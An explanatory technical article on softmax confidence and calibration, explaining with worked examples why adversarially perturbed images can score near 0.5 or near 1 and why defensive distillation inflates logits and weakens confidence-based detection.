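# Softmax Confidence Under Attack: Near-Equal Scores, Overconfidence After Distillation, and the Limits of Detection

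## What a softmax score is and what it is used for

A neural network that sorts images, sounds or texts into classes uses a function called softmax at its last step to produce one positive number for each class. These numbers add up to 1 and look like probabilities, so people read the largest as a measure of how far to trust the answer. For example, a hospital might act on a diagnosis scored at 0.97 and hand one scored at 0.55 to a doctor.

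That reading becomes risky when somebody deliberately alters the input to make the network get it wrong. Suppose an attacker takes a photograph that an ordinary network correctly labels "cat" and changes the pixels little by little, stopping as soon as the label becomes "dog". The scores might then be 0.48 for "cat" and 0.52 for "dog". The answer is wrong, but the scores show that it was close. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a training method called defensive distillation as protection against such attacks. A network trained this way can label the same kind of altered photograph "dog" with a score of 0.999, even though it computes the score with the same softmax formula. (These are round figures for illustration.)

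### Logits, softmax and temperature

The layer before softmax gives each class a raw score, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the function with one extra constant, the temperature T:

$$\text{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

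Here z_i is the logit of class i. Networks in ordinary use run at T = 1. A higher temperature evens the scores out, and a lower one sharpens them. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the scores come to:

| Temperature | Cat (logit 4) | Dog (logit 2) | Fox (logit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| 100 | 0.339 | 0.332 | 0.329 |

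The label is "cat" in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, but the confidence does change. Confidence here means the largest softmax score, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), and at T = 1 it is 0.844. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the next-largest logit, here 4 − 2 = 2. Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a network with larger logits produces higher confidence for the same label.

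A classifier can give a high softmax score when its answer is wrong, or even when its input is meaningless. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which named a digit with an average confidence of 91%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that softmax output has the mathematical form of a probability distribution but need not match the true probabilities of the classes.

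### Calibration

One can measure whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If the two agree, the classifier is calibrated, so about 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Guo and colleagues write this condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence.

A finite test set rarely holds many predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.8, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a network's predictions fall into two bins. One holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.70 and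 an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Both gaps in this example show overconfidence, which is typical of large modern networks. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a network for putting a high score on the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve on that measure by raising its confidence, and a large network has plenty of capacity to do so.

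### Adversarial examples and when an attack stops

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Carlini and Wagner measure the size of the change in three ways: the number of pixels that differ, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any single pixel.

Papernot and colleagues describe making such an input as a loop. The attacker, who has access to the network or to a good copy of it, works out how strongly each part of the input affects the class, uses this to choose a small change, applies it and checks the label. If the label is not the target, the attacker repeats these steps on the altered input. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) restates an early attack of this kind on digit images. It switches pixels fully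 on or off, two at a time, and stops when the image gets the target label or more than 112 pixels have changed.

This kind of rule produces a minimal adversarial example, an image altered only until the predicted label changes. The image lies just past the decision boundary, where two classes have equal logits. On an ordinary network the two classes' scores are therefore nearly equal, which is why they are 0.48 and 0.52.

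An attacker can also keep going. The main attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* looks for an altered image x′ that is close to the original and also makes this quantity small:

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. f is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than t. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum when the logit of t equals the highest of the others. With κ = 7, f keeps falling until t leads by 7, which in a two-class network means a score of 0.999. The result is called a high-confidence adversarial example. An ordinary network can therefore also be wrong with a score near 1 if the attacker optimizes for it. The distilled network is unusual because it can produce such scores even when the attacker does not.

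Confidence is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength, though researchers have often used it as one, calling an adversarial example strong if its score was high and weak if it was low. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, found that this fails for both high and low scores. They altered a picture of an arctic fox in three ways so that an image classifier called it a radio, each time with a confidence of 1. The winning logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, while no genuine image in their validation set had produced one above about 52. Once the score rounds to 1, it no longer reflects such differences. They also raised the logits of two wrong classes together. Confidence stayed at about 0.6 while the images became steadily better at fooling a second network as well. A score a little above 0.5 may therefore come from an attack that stopped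 early or from one that raised the logits of two classes very far.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced it under that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) as a way to get the performance of a large model from a small one. An ordinary training label is a hard label, which assigns an image to only one class, such as the digit 7. The teacher's scores form a soft label, which might assign the same image an 80% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 1.

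Soft labels carry information because a teacher's mistakes have a pattern. Hinton and colleagues point out that a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that this is still many times more likely than its being mistaken for a carrot. A teacher may give one handwritten 2 a score of 10⁻⁶ for being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ for being a 7, and differences that small hardly affect the student's training. Raising the temperature T increases these small scores. At T = 20, the same logits give the 3 about half the score of the 2, and the 7 a little over a third. The student trains at the teacher's high temperature and is then used at T = 1.

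On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Defensive distillation uses this procedure to try to make a network more resistant to attack, with a teacher and student of the same architecture.

### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

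If wrong answers tend to have lower scores, a defender can pick a threshold and refuse to answer when the score is below it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) formally defines this rule as outputting the predicted class if the confidence score is at least the threshold τ and abstaining otherwise. When used against attacks, the rule can reject a clean input, which is a false alarm, or accept an attacked one, which is a miss.

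In a hypothetical example, four clean inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four attacked inputs have confidences of 0.52, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.999. A threshold of 0.58 gives no false alarms and two misses. Raising it to 0.80 catches one more attack but adds one false alarm. Any threshold high enough to catch the attack at 0.999 also rejects every clean input.

Each threshold gives a different pair of error rates, so researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the example, the attacked input has the lower confidence in 11 of the 16 pairs of one attacked and one clean input, so the AUROC is 69%.

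A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is far rarer than the other, and attacks may well be rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for every attack.

### Calibration, ranking and an opponent

People often treat three separate questions about a network's confidence as a single question of reliability: whether the scores match accuracy on average, whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, and whether they still do when an opponent chooses the input.

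A model's confidence scores can match its accuracy on average without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right, with errors only where it confuses minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, but right and wrong answers get the same score, so no threshold can separate them and the AUROC is 50%.

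In real networks, confidence scores often rank predictions well but are poorly calibrated. The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested had an average confidence of 86% on the images it got wrong, which is misleadingly high if read as the probability of being correct. But its confidence was usually even higher on the images it got right, so the score detected ordinary errors with an AUROC of 97%.

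Improving calibration therefore does little for detection. As Dey and colleagues note, any correction that changes the scores but keeps their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. The most widely used correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single constant T fitted on held-out data, which nearly preserves the order but can change it. At T = 1, an input with logits of 3, 1.2 and 1.2 has a confidence of 0.75, and one with logits of 3, 2 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73. At T = 2, their order reverses, with confidences of 0.55 and 0.62. Such swaps have little effect. When Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three networks that sort images into a hundred classes, calibration error fell each time, but the gap between the networks' ranking and an ideal one stayed largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed that gap the most,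 because it can reorder the inputs.

Calibration and AUROC are both averages over a population of inputs, usually an unaltered test set. An attacker does not draw inputs from that population. The 2023 paper *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* defines the attacker's aim as breaking the statistical link between uncertainty and error, whether or not the prediction is right.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) altered images to raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels or accuracy. In the worst version, an attacker who knows the true labels pushes the confidence of every wrong answer towards 1 and that of every right answer towards the lowest value that keeps its label. Every wrong answer then has higher confidence than every right one. For a classifier with accuracy q and K classes, the calibration error can reach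 1 − q/K, which is 0.91 with ten classes and 90% accuracy.

Defences that keep the label stable do not rule this out. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can stay correct under attack while becoming arbitrarily over- or underconfident, and they propose a bound on the calibration gap under attack. For each confidence bin, the bound is the sum of the calibration gap on clean data, an allowance for sampling error, and the perturbation size times the steepness of the confidence function. On medical images resembling those used to fit it, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. But they estimate steepness from the gradient at the clean input, so if a network's confidence is almost flat there and drops sharply nearby, the estimate would be close to zero and the bound far too low.

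Simple thresholds have a similar weakness. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that adversarial examples that stop at a score of around 50% are often easy to tell from clean images, which tend to have higher confidence. The cat at 0.52 is one such example. But this depends on when the attack stops, which the attacker can change, and Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that attackers can already get past this type of detector.

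## What the arithmetic of softmax implies for perturbed inputs

Softmax confidence on an attacked image depends on how far past the decision boundary the attack stopped and on how large the network's logits are. Neither has to do with whether the answer is right, so a score of 0.52 need not be a sign that something is wrong with the input.

### Confidence and margin

Take an input on which two classes have much larger logits than all the others. The remaining exponentials are negligible, so if z₁ is the larger logit and z₂ the smaller, softmax reduces to

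$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where m is the margin. With only two classes the formula is exact. The size of the logits drops out and only their difference remains, so logits of 5 and 4.9 give the same confidence as 500 and 499.9. This is how Ozbulak and colleagues could raise two wrong logits very far while confidence stayed near 0.6, which takes a gap of only 0.4.

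Each additional class adds a term to the denominator and lowers the confidence a little. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the first two classes alone would give a confidence of 0.881, and the third lowers it to 0.844. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) makes the formula exact for any number of classes by subtracting the logarithm of the other classes' summed exponentials, instead of the next-largest logit, to get the margin. In the example, this margin is 1.69, which gives 0.844. The two definitions give nearly the same margin when one of the other classes has a much larger logit than the rest.

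A minimal attack stops just past m = 0, where the formula gives about 0.5. If it stops at m = 0.1, the wrong class scores 0.525 and the right one 0.475. The near-tie comes from the stopping rule, so it is not evidence that the network has detected the attack.

Carlini and Wagner followed a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small photographs, and found that the logit of the target class changes almost linearly. The softmax score of that class therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat around the original image and steep at the decision boundary. The gradient of one loss based on this score averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger.

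### Larger logits and the low-confidence band

A second network with every logit 83 times larger would have the same decision boundaries, but the margin of 0.1 would become 8.3 and the confidence would rise from 0.525 to 0.99975. Carlini and Wagner measured this ratio between the average logit sizes of a digit classifier with and without defensive distillation. Real distillation does not multiply every logit by the same number, but uniform scaling isolates the effect of logit size.

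The table follows a hypothetical cat image as a perturbation moves it toward the class "dog". On the ordinary network, the "cat" logit starts 10 above the "dog" logit, and the difference shrinks steadily to zero at the boundary.

| Share of the way to the boundary | Logit difference, ordinary | "Cat" score, ordinary | Logit difference, scaled | "Cat" score, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.993 | 415 | 1.000 |
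| 90% | 1 | 0.731 | 83 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.525 | 8.3 | 0.99975 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.83 | 0.696 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 101% | −0.1 | 0.475 | −8.3 | 0.00025 |

Both networks give the two classes equal scores at the boundary. But the surrounding band of low-confidence inputs is 83 times narrower on the scaled network, and an ordinary attack step crosses it entirely. Moving from 99% to 101% of the distance to the boundary raises the "dog" score from 0.475 to 0.525 on the ordinary network and from 0.00025 to 0.99975 on the scaled one.

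Attackers cannot make their steps as small as they like. Some attacks on digits switch whole pixels on or off. Others search over continuous values, but a valid image has whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner round their results at the end. Rounding that shifts the margin by 0.05 on the ordinary network shifts it by 4.15 on the scaled one, enough to take an image from an exact tie to a confidence of 0.984.

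The narrower band also makes a fixed rejection threshold ineffective. A threshold τ rejects inputs with margins below ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so a threshold of 0.9 rejects those below ln 9, or about 2.2. On the scaled network, that margin corresponds to only 0.026 in the original units. Raising the threshold helps little because the logarithm grows slowly. A threshold of 0.999 reaches 0.083 in the original units and still misses the example at 0.1. To reject the same images as before, the defender would need a threshold about 10⁻⁷⁹ below 1.

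A smaller increase in scale raises confidence less. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) applied defensive distillation at a temperature of 30 to a network that separates two digits, and its logits became roughly 15 times larger. Scaling by that factor turns a margin of 0.1 into 1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.82. A detector that flags confidence below 0.9 would still flag this input.

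### What rescaling preserves

Rescaling the logits does not change the predicted label, as the temperature table showed. With two classes it also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, because confidence rises with the margin and every margin grows by the same factor. In exact arithmetic, a detector's AUROC on a given set of images would therefore be the same for the ordinary and the scaled network. A defender who rejects the 5% of inputs with the lowest confidence would reject the same images on both networks. But a defender who keeps a threshold of 0.9 would accept nearly every input on the scaled network.

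With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence, as in the earlier example of temperature scaling. Rabanser and Papernot write confidence at temperature T as 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of e^(−gap/T) over the losing classes and each gap is the top logit minus that class's logit. Two inputs swap places at a temperature where their sums are equal, which requires an unusual match between their logits. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank differently at each of three temperatures. The table adds a fourth temperature, 0.1, to that example.

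| Image | Margin | Confidence at T = 3 | T = 1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.328 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.765 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.296 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.997 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.299 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.896 |

Image A has the highest confidence at T = 1, even though its top two classes are the closest to a tie, because its other two classes have low scores. Image B has three equally strong competing classes, which together lower its confidence. As the temperature falls, or equivalently as the logits grow, the closest competing class increasingly dominates the sum, and at T = 0.1 the images rank by margin, in the order B, C, A. In principle, larger logits could therefore make confidence slightly better at identifying minimal adversarial examples, which have the smallest margins, but computers store scores with limited precision.

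### Rounding to exactly 1

Most networks compute their scores in 32-bit or shorter numbers. 32-bit numbers can represent values as small as 10⁻³⁸, but they are spaced much more widely around 1, where adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ has no effect. Barron and colleagues trace the effect of this rounding on softmax, where standard code computes 1 + e^(−m). In 32-bit arithmetic, this sum is exactly 1 once m passes 16.6, so the confidence is exactly 1 as well.

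On the network with 83-fold logits, this happens very close to the boundary:

| Number format | Margin at which confidence becomes 1 | Same margin in original units | Ordinary network's confidence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, every two-class input with a confidence above 0.55 on the ordinary network gets a confidence of exactly 1 on the scaled one. Rescaling alone would still rank an input at 0.9999 above one at 0.56, but rounding makes their scores equal. Of the three images above, A would score 0.99994 with its logits multiplied by 83, while B and C would both score 1.

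No threshold can separate inputs with the same score. Rabanser and Papernot bound the resulting error in a selective classifier by κ/n, where n is the number of test inputs and κ is the largest number of them that share one score. The bound is negligible when ties are rare, but it is close to 1, and therefore useless to a defender, when most inputs score exactly 1.

The information lost when the top score rounds to 1 survives in the small scores and the logits. Small scores lie near zero, where the number format can represent finer differences. According to Barron and colleagues, they stay positive up to a margin of about 88, so the runner-up's score can still distinguish inputs whose top score is 1. The logits keep the full margin. The three researchers also rewrote the code for the logarithm of softmax so that it never adds 1 to e^(−m) directly. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, standard code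 returns a log-score of exactly 0 for the first class, while theirs returns the correct small negative number.

Rounding can also make a network look harder to attack than it is. Many attacks follow the gradient of cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the softmax scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that this gradient becomes exactly zero when the correct class's score rounds to 1 and the others round to 0. They examined a photograph classifier whose gradients were zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack mostly failed. Dividing the classifier's logits by a constant left its predicted labels unchanged but restored the gradients, and the attack then found many more adversarial examples.

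Croce and Hein's remedy was a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is 2/3, and it stays 2/3 if all three logits are multiplied by 83.

### When a score estimates a probability

If scale alone can move a score from 0.525 to 0.99975, it is fair to ask why anyone reads softmax scores as probabilities. The justification comes from the way networks learn. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which for a single example is −ln of the score on the correct class. Suppose the data contain 100 images that the network cannot tell apart, 80 of cats and 20 of dogs. If it gives "cat" a score of q on all of them, the average loss is

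$$-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

The average cross-entropy is 0.526 at q = 0.7, 0.500 at q = 0.8 and 0.545 at q = 0.9, with its minimum at exactly 0.8, the true class frequency. In general, average cross-entropy is lowest when the scores equal the true class frequencies. In this sense, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) treats a softmax score as an estimate of the probability of a class given the input.

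The argument assumes a flexible enough network and plenty of data, and it holds only for inputs like those in training. The loss is an average over such inputs, so the network can give any score to an input that almost never occurs among them without noticeably raising the loss. Adversarial examples are this rare because random variation in photographs would hardly ever produce the exact pixel changes that an attacker computes.

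Training can also leave the scale of the logits poorly determined even on the training data. For a two-class prediction with a margin of 2, doubling all the logits lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 if the prediction is correct, but raises it from 2.13 to 4.02 if it is wrong. Mistakes therefore limit the scale. Once a network makes no mistakes on its training data, that limit disappears, and the growth in confidence that Guo and colleagues described can continue. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that learned modular arithmetic. They found that after the networks stopped making mistakes on the training data, training updates aligned strongly with the direction that enlarges the logits without changing any prediction.

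Barron and colleagues studied where the growth ends, also on modular arithmetic and with rounding errors removed. With weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every step, the margin levelled off near ln(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the training algorithm that prevents division by zero. The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a margin of about 18. Without weight decay, the margin kept rising. These are toy tasks, but they show that a technical setting can determine a network's confidence when the data no longer do.

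### High confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a large class of networks assigns some label a probability close to 1 on inputs far enough from the training data. The result covers ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, including those with the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

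The theorem concerns an input x multiplied by a number α. If no region has two classes whose logits have identical slopes in every direction, then for almost every x, the network's score for one class approaches 1 as α grows.

In the proof, a ray from the origin crosses only finitely many regions and eventually stays in one, because the regions are convex and finite in number. There, every logit changes at a constant rate, so the class whose logit grows fastest increases its lead over the others without limit. If the "cat" logit starts 3 behind the "dog" logit but gains 0.5 on it for every unit of α, the margin is 0.5α − 3. It is zero at α = 6 and 7 at α = 20, where the two-class formula gives a confidence of 0.999. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. Raising the temperature does not prevent overconfidence, because the same confidence is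 still reached at a larger α.

Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for one of small photographs in ten classes and 28.1 for one of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. But when they clipped those values to the valid range, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images.

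The effect depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, give all classes nearly equal scores far away. Many newer networks include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, so they do not meet the theorem's conditions. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded on every input if gradient descent has trained the network to convergence on squared error. They also show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data equally well but have unbounded outputs, so the training procedure matters. Bounded logits can still produce extreme confidence. If each lies between −10 and 10, the margin can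 reach 20, which gives a score that rounds to 1.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not by itself explain high confidence after a small perturbation. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also describes only the far end of a ray, while an attacker who changes a photograph slightly stays close to the original. There, the margin can grow only by the local slope of the logits times the distance moved. If the margin grows by 2 per unit of distance, an image 0.05 past the boundary has a margin of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.525, regardless of how the network behaves far away. If the logits are 83 times larger, the slope is 166 and the confidence is 0.99975.

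Hein and colleagues call adversarial examples a related but different problem, and one of their experiments suggests how the two are related. They trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to raise confidence, but never on adversarial examples. Average confidence on adversarial examples still fell from 1.00 to 0.63 for the ten-class photographs and to 0.37 for the house numbers. The AUROC for detecting these attacks by confidence rose from 3% to 51% on the photographs, which is no better than guessing, and from 0.4% to 78% on the house numbers.

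## Defensive distillation and its first tests

Large logits are a side effect of defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues wanted a network whose output changes little when its input is slightly altered, while keeping its architecture, accuracy and speed nearly the same. They focused on altered inputs close to the training data, because people can easily spot the ones far from it.

### The procedure

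Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on ordinary hard labels, dividing its logits by a temperature T above 1 before softmax.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and keep its scores as soft labels.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on the same images at the same T, using the soft labels instead of the hard ones.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and put it into use.

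Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, explain that the last step serves to increase the student's confidence.

Defensive distillation differs from the procedure of Hinton and colleagues in the size of the student and in when the temperature is raised. It trains the teacher at temperature T, whereas they raised the temperature only after the teacher had finished training. The second difference has a large effect on confidence.

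### The argument from soft labels

At a conference in May 2016, Papernot and colleagues presented two intuitions behind the method, "constraining training" and "reducing Jacobian amplitudes". The constraint comes from the soft labels. With hard labels, training keeps pushing the correct class's score towards 1 and the others towards 0, even for an image that could pass for either of two classes. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7 that the teacher scores at 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The student's loss on this image is

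$$-0.6\ln F_7 - 0.4\ln F_1$$

where F₇ and F₁ are the student's scores for the two digits. The loss is 0.67 if the student reproduces the teacher's scores and 1.85 if it gives "7" a score of 0.99 and "1" a score of 0.01. Papernot and colleagues argued that a student trained this way fits individual images less tightly, so it should cope better with images it has not seen, including altered ones.

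The student has the same architecture as the teacher and learns from the same images. As Papernot and colleagues point out, the loss is lowest when the student's scores equal the teacher's, so perfect training would copy the teacher, including its weaknesses. They reply that real training is only approximate and that the student did better in their experiments. The benefit then depends on how real training differs from perfect training, which they do not explain in this argument.

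They also drew on a theorem from learning theory, under which a training method generalises to new data if it fits the training data well and replacing one training example hardly changes its results. They argued that soft labels at a suitable temperature meet the second condition, but acknowledged that they had not strictly proved that the student generalises better. Even a full proof would have covered only new data from the same source as the training data, and an attacker's images do not come from that source.

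### The Jacobian argument

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how much each output score changes when each input value changes slightly. Many attacks use it to choose which pixels to alter, so smaller derivatives should make an attack harder. Papernot and colleagues worked out these derivatives for softmax at temperature T. With two classes, their formula reduces to

$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_1F_2\,\frac{\partial (z_1-z_2)}{\partial x}$$

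where x is the value of one pixel, z₁ and z₂ are the logits, and F₁ and F₂ are the scores. Because of the factor 1/T, they concluded that a higher temperature shrinks every derivative as long as the logits stay the same.

Raising the softmax temperature T reduces the derivative of a score with respect to a pixel near a decision boundary, but it can increase the derivative for images that the network already classifies with high confidence. Suppose an image has a margin of 2, which grows by 3 for each unit of change in the pixel. The derivative is 0.315 at T = 1 and 0.037 at T = 20. At a margin of 10 and T = 1, the scores are so close to 1 and 0 that their product, and therefore the derivative, is tiny. Raising T to 20 makes the derivative about 260 times larger.

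A bigger problem is that the logits grow during distillation. In training, the logits are divided by T before softmax receives them, so a network that makes its logits T times larger gets exactly the same scores, loss and derivatives as an ordinary network at T = 1. Training lowers the loss, which pushes the logits toward these larger values. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a digit classifier's logits summed to an average of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100, which is the 83-fold increase used in the examples above. When the student is used at T = 1, these larger logits are no longer divided by T.

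The table continues the example with a margin of 2, assuming that training at T = 20 makes every logit exactly 20 times larger.

| Network | Derivative for the image | Derivative at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits, T = 1 | 0.315 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary logits, T = 20 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| Logits 20 times larger, T = 20 | 0.315 | 0.75 |
| Logits 20 times larger, T = 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 15 |

The Jacobian argument applies to the second row, but the last row shows the student in use. The derivative of its score at the image is almost zero because the score is almost exactly 1. At the boundary, its output is 20 times steeper than the ordinary network's. The boundary is in the same place as the ordinary network's, so an attacker has to change the image by the same amount.

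The return to T = 1 also removes the uncertainty that the student was supposed to learn from the soft labels. Suppose the student learns to score the badly written 7 at T = 20 as 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for another digit, a ratio of 1.5. At T = 1 the ratio becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the score for "7" rises to 0.9997.

Hinton and colleagues' version largely avoids this. They show that at high temperatures, training the student amounts to matching its logits to the teacher's, apart from a constant added to all of them. They train the teacher normally, so the student's logits are about the usual size and its confidence at T = 1 is ordinary too.

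Papernot and colleagues knew of the gap in their argument. They suggested that the student's lower sensitivity is stored in its weights and so survives the change of temperature, which alters neither the weights nor the order of the classes. They wrote that this matched their experiments but that "further formal analysis is needed". Carlini and Wagner's measurement suggests that the weights mainly store the compensation for T.

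### Attack success on digits and photographs

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. For each set they built a nine-layer network with four convolutional layers, two pooling layers, two fully connected layers and a softmax layer. Without distillation, the networks correctly classified 99.51% of the test digits and 80.95% of the test photographs.

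The attack was the pixel-pair attack described above, which Papernot, McDaniel and others had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). To pick each pair, it estimates how much the output for the target class would rise, and the combined output for the other classes would fall, if both pixels were brightened. On an ordinary digit classifier it succeeded 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

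The limit of 112 changed input values (14.29% of a digit's pixels) came from an experiment in the same paper, in which people labelled altered digits. They labelled 90% correctly when the number of changes was below the limit and 71% when it was above, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the same limit allows changes to 3.6% of the input.

Papernot and colleagues picked 100 images from each test set and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 900 attempts per network. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

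| Distillation temperature | Photographs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At T = 100, the attack reached only 4 of the 900 targets on digits and 46 on photographs. Small differences between the rows mean little, since a rate of 1.45% is 13 targets and all the targets come from the same 100 images. But the overall drop is far too large to be chance, and the students lost little accuracy. At T = 20, they classified 99.05% of the digits and 81.39% of the photographs correctly.

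The gradients that the attack uses also shrank. Without distillation, their average size was above 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 test photographs and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of them. After distillation at T = 100, the counts were 172 and 7,908. Papernot and colleagues reported reductions by factors of up to 10³⁰ and took this as a sign that the network had become smoother.

Larger logits alone can produce the same reduction. If all logits grow 83-fold, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 10³⁰ for any image whose margin on the ordinary network was about 0.9, a margin that corresponds to a confidence of only 0.71. The experiments ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent values this small, so many of the 7,908 gradients were probably exactly zero.

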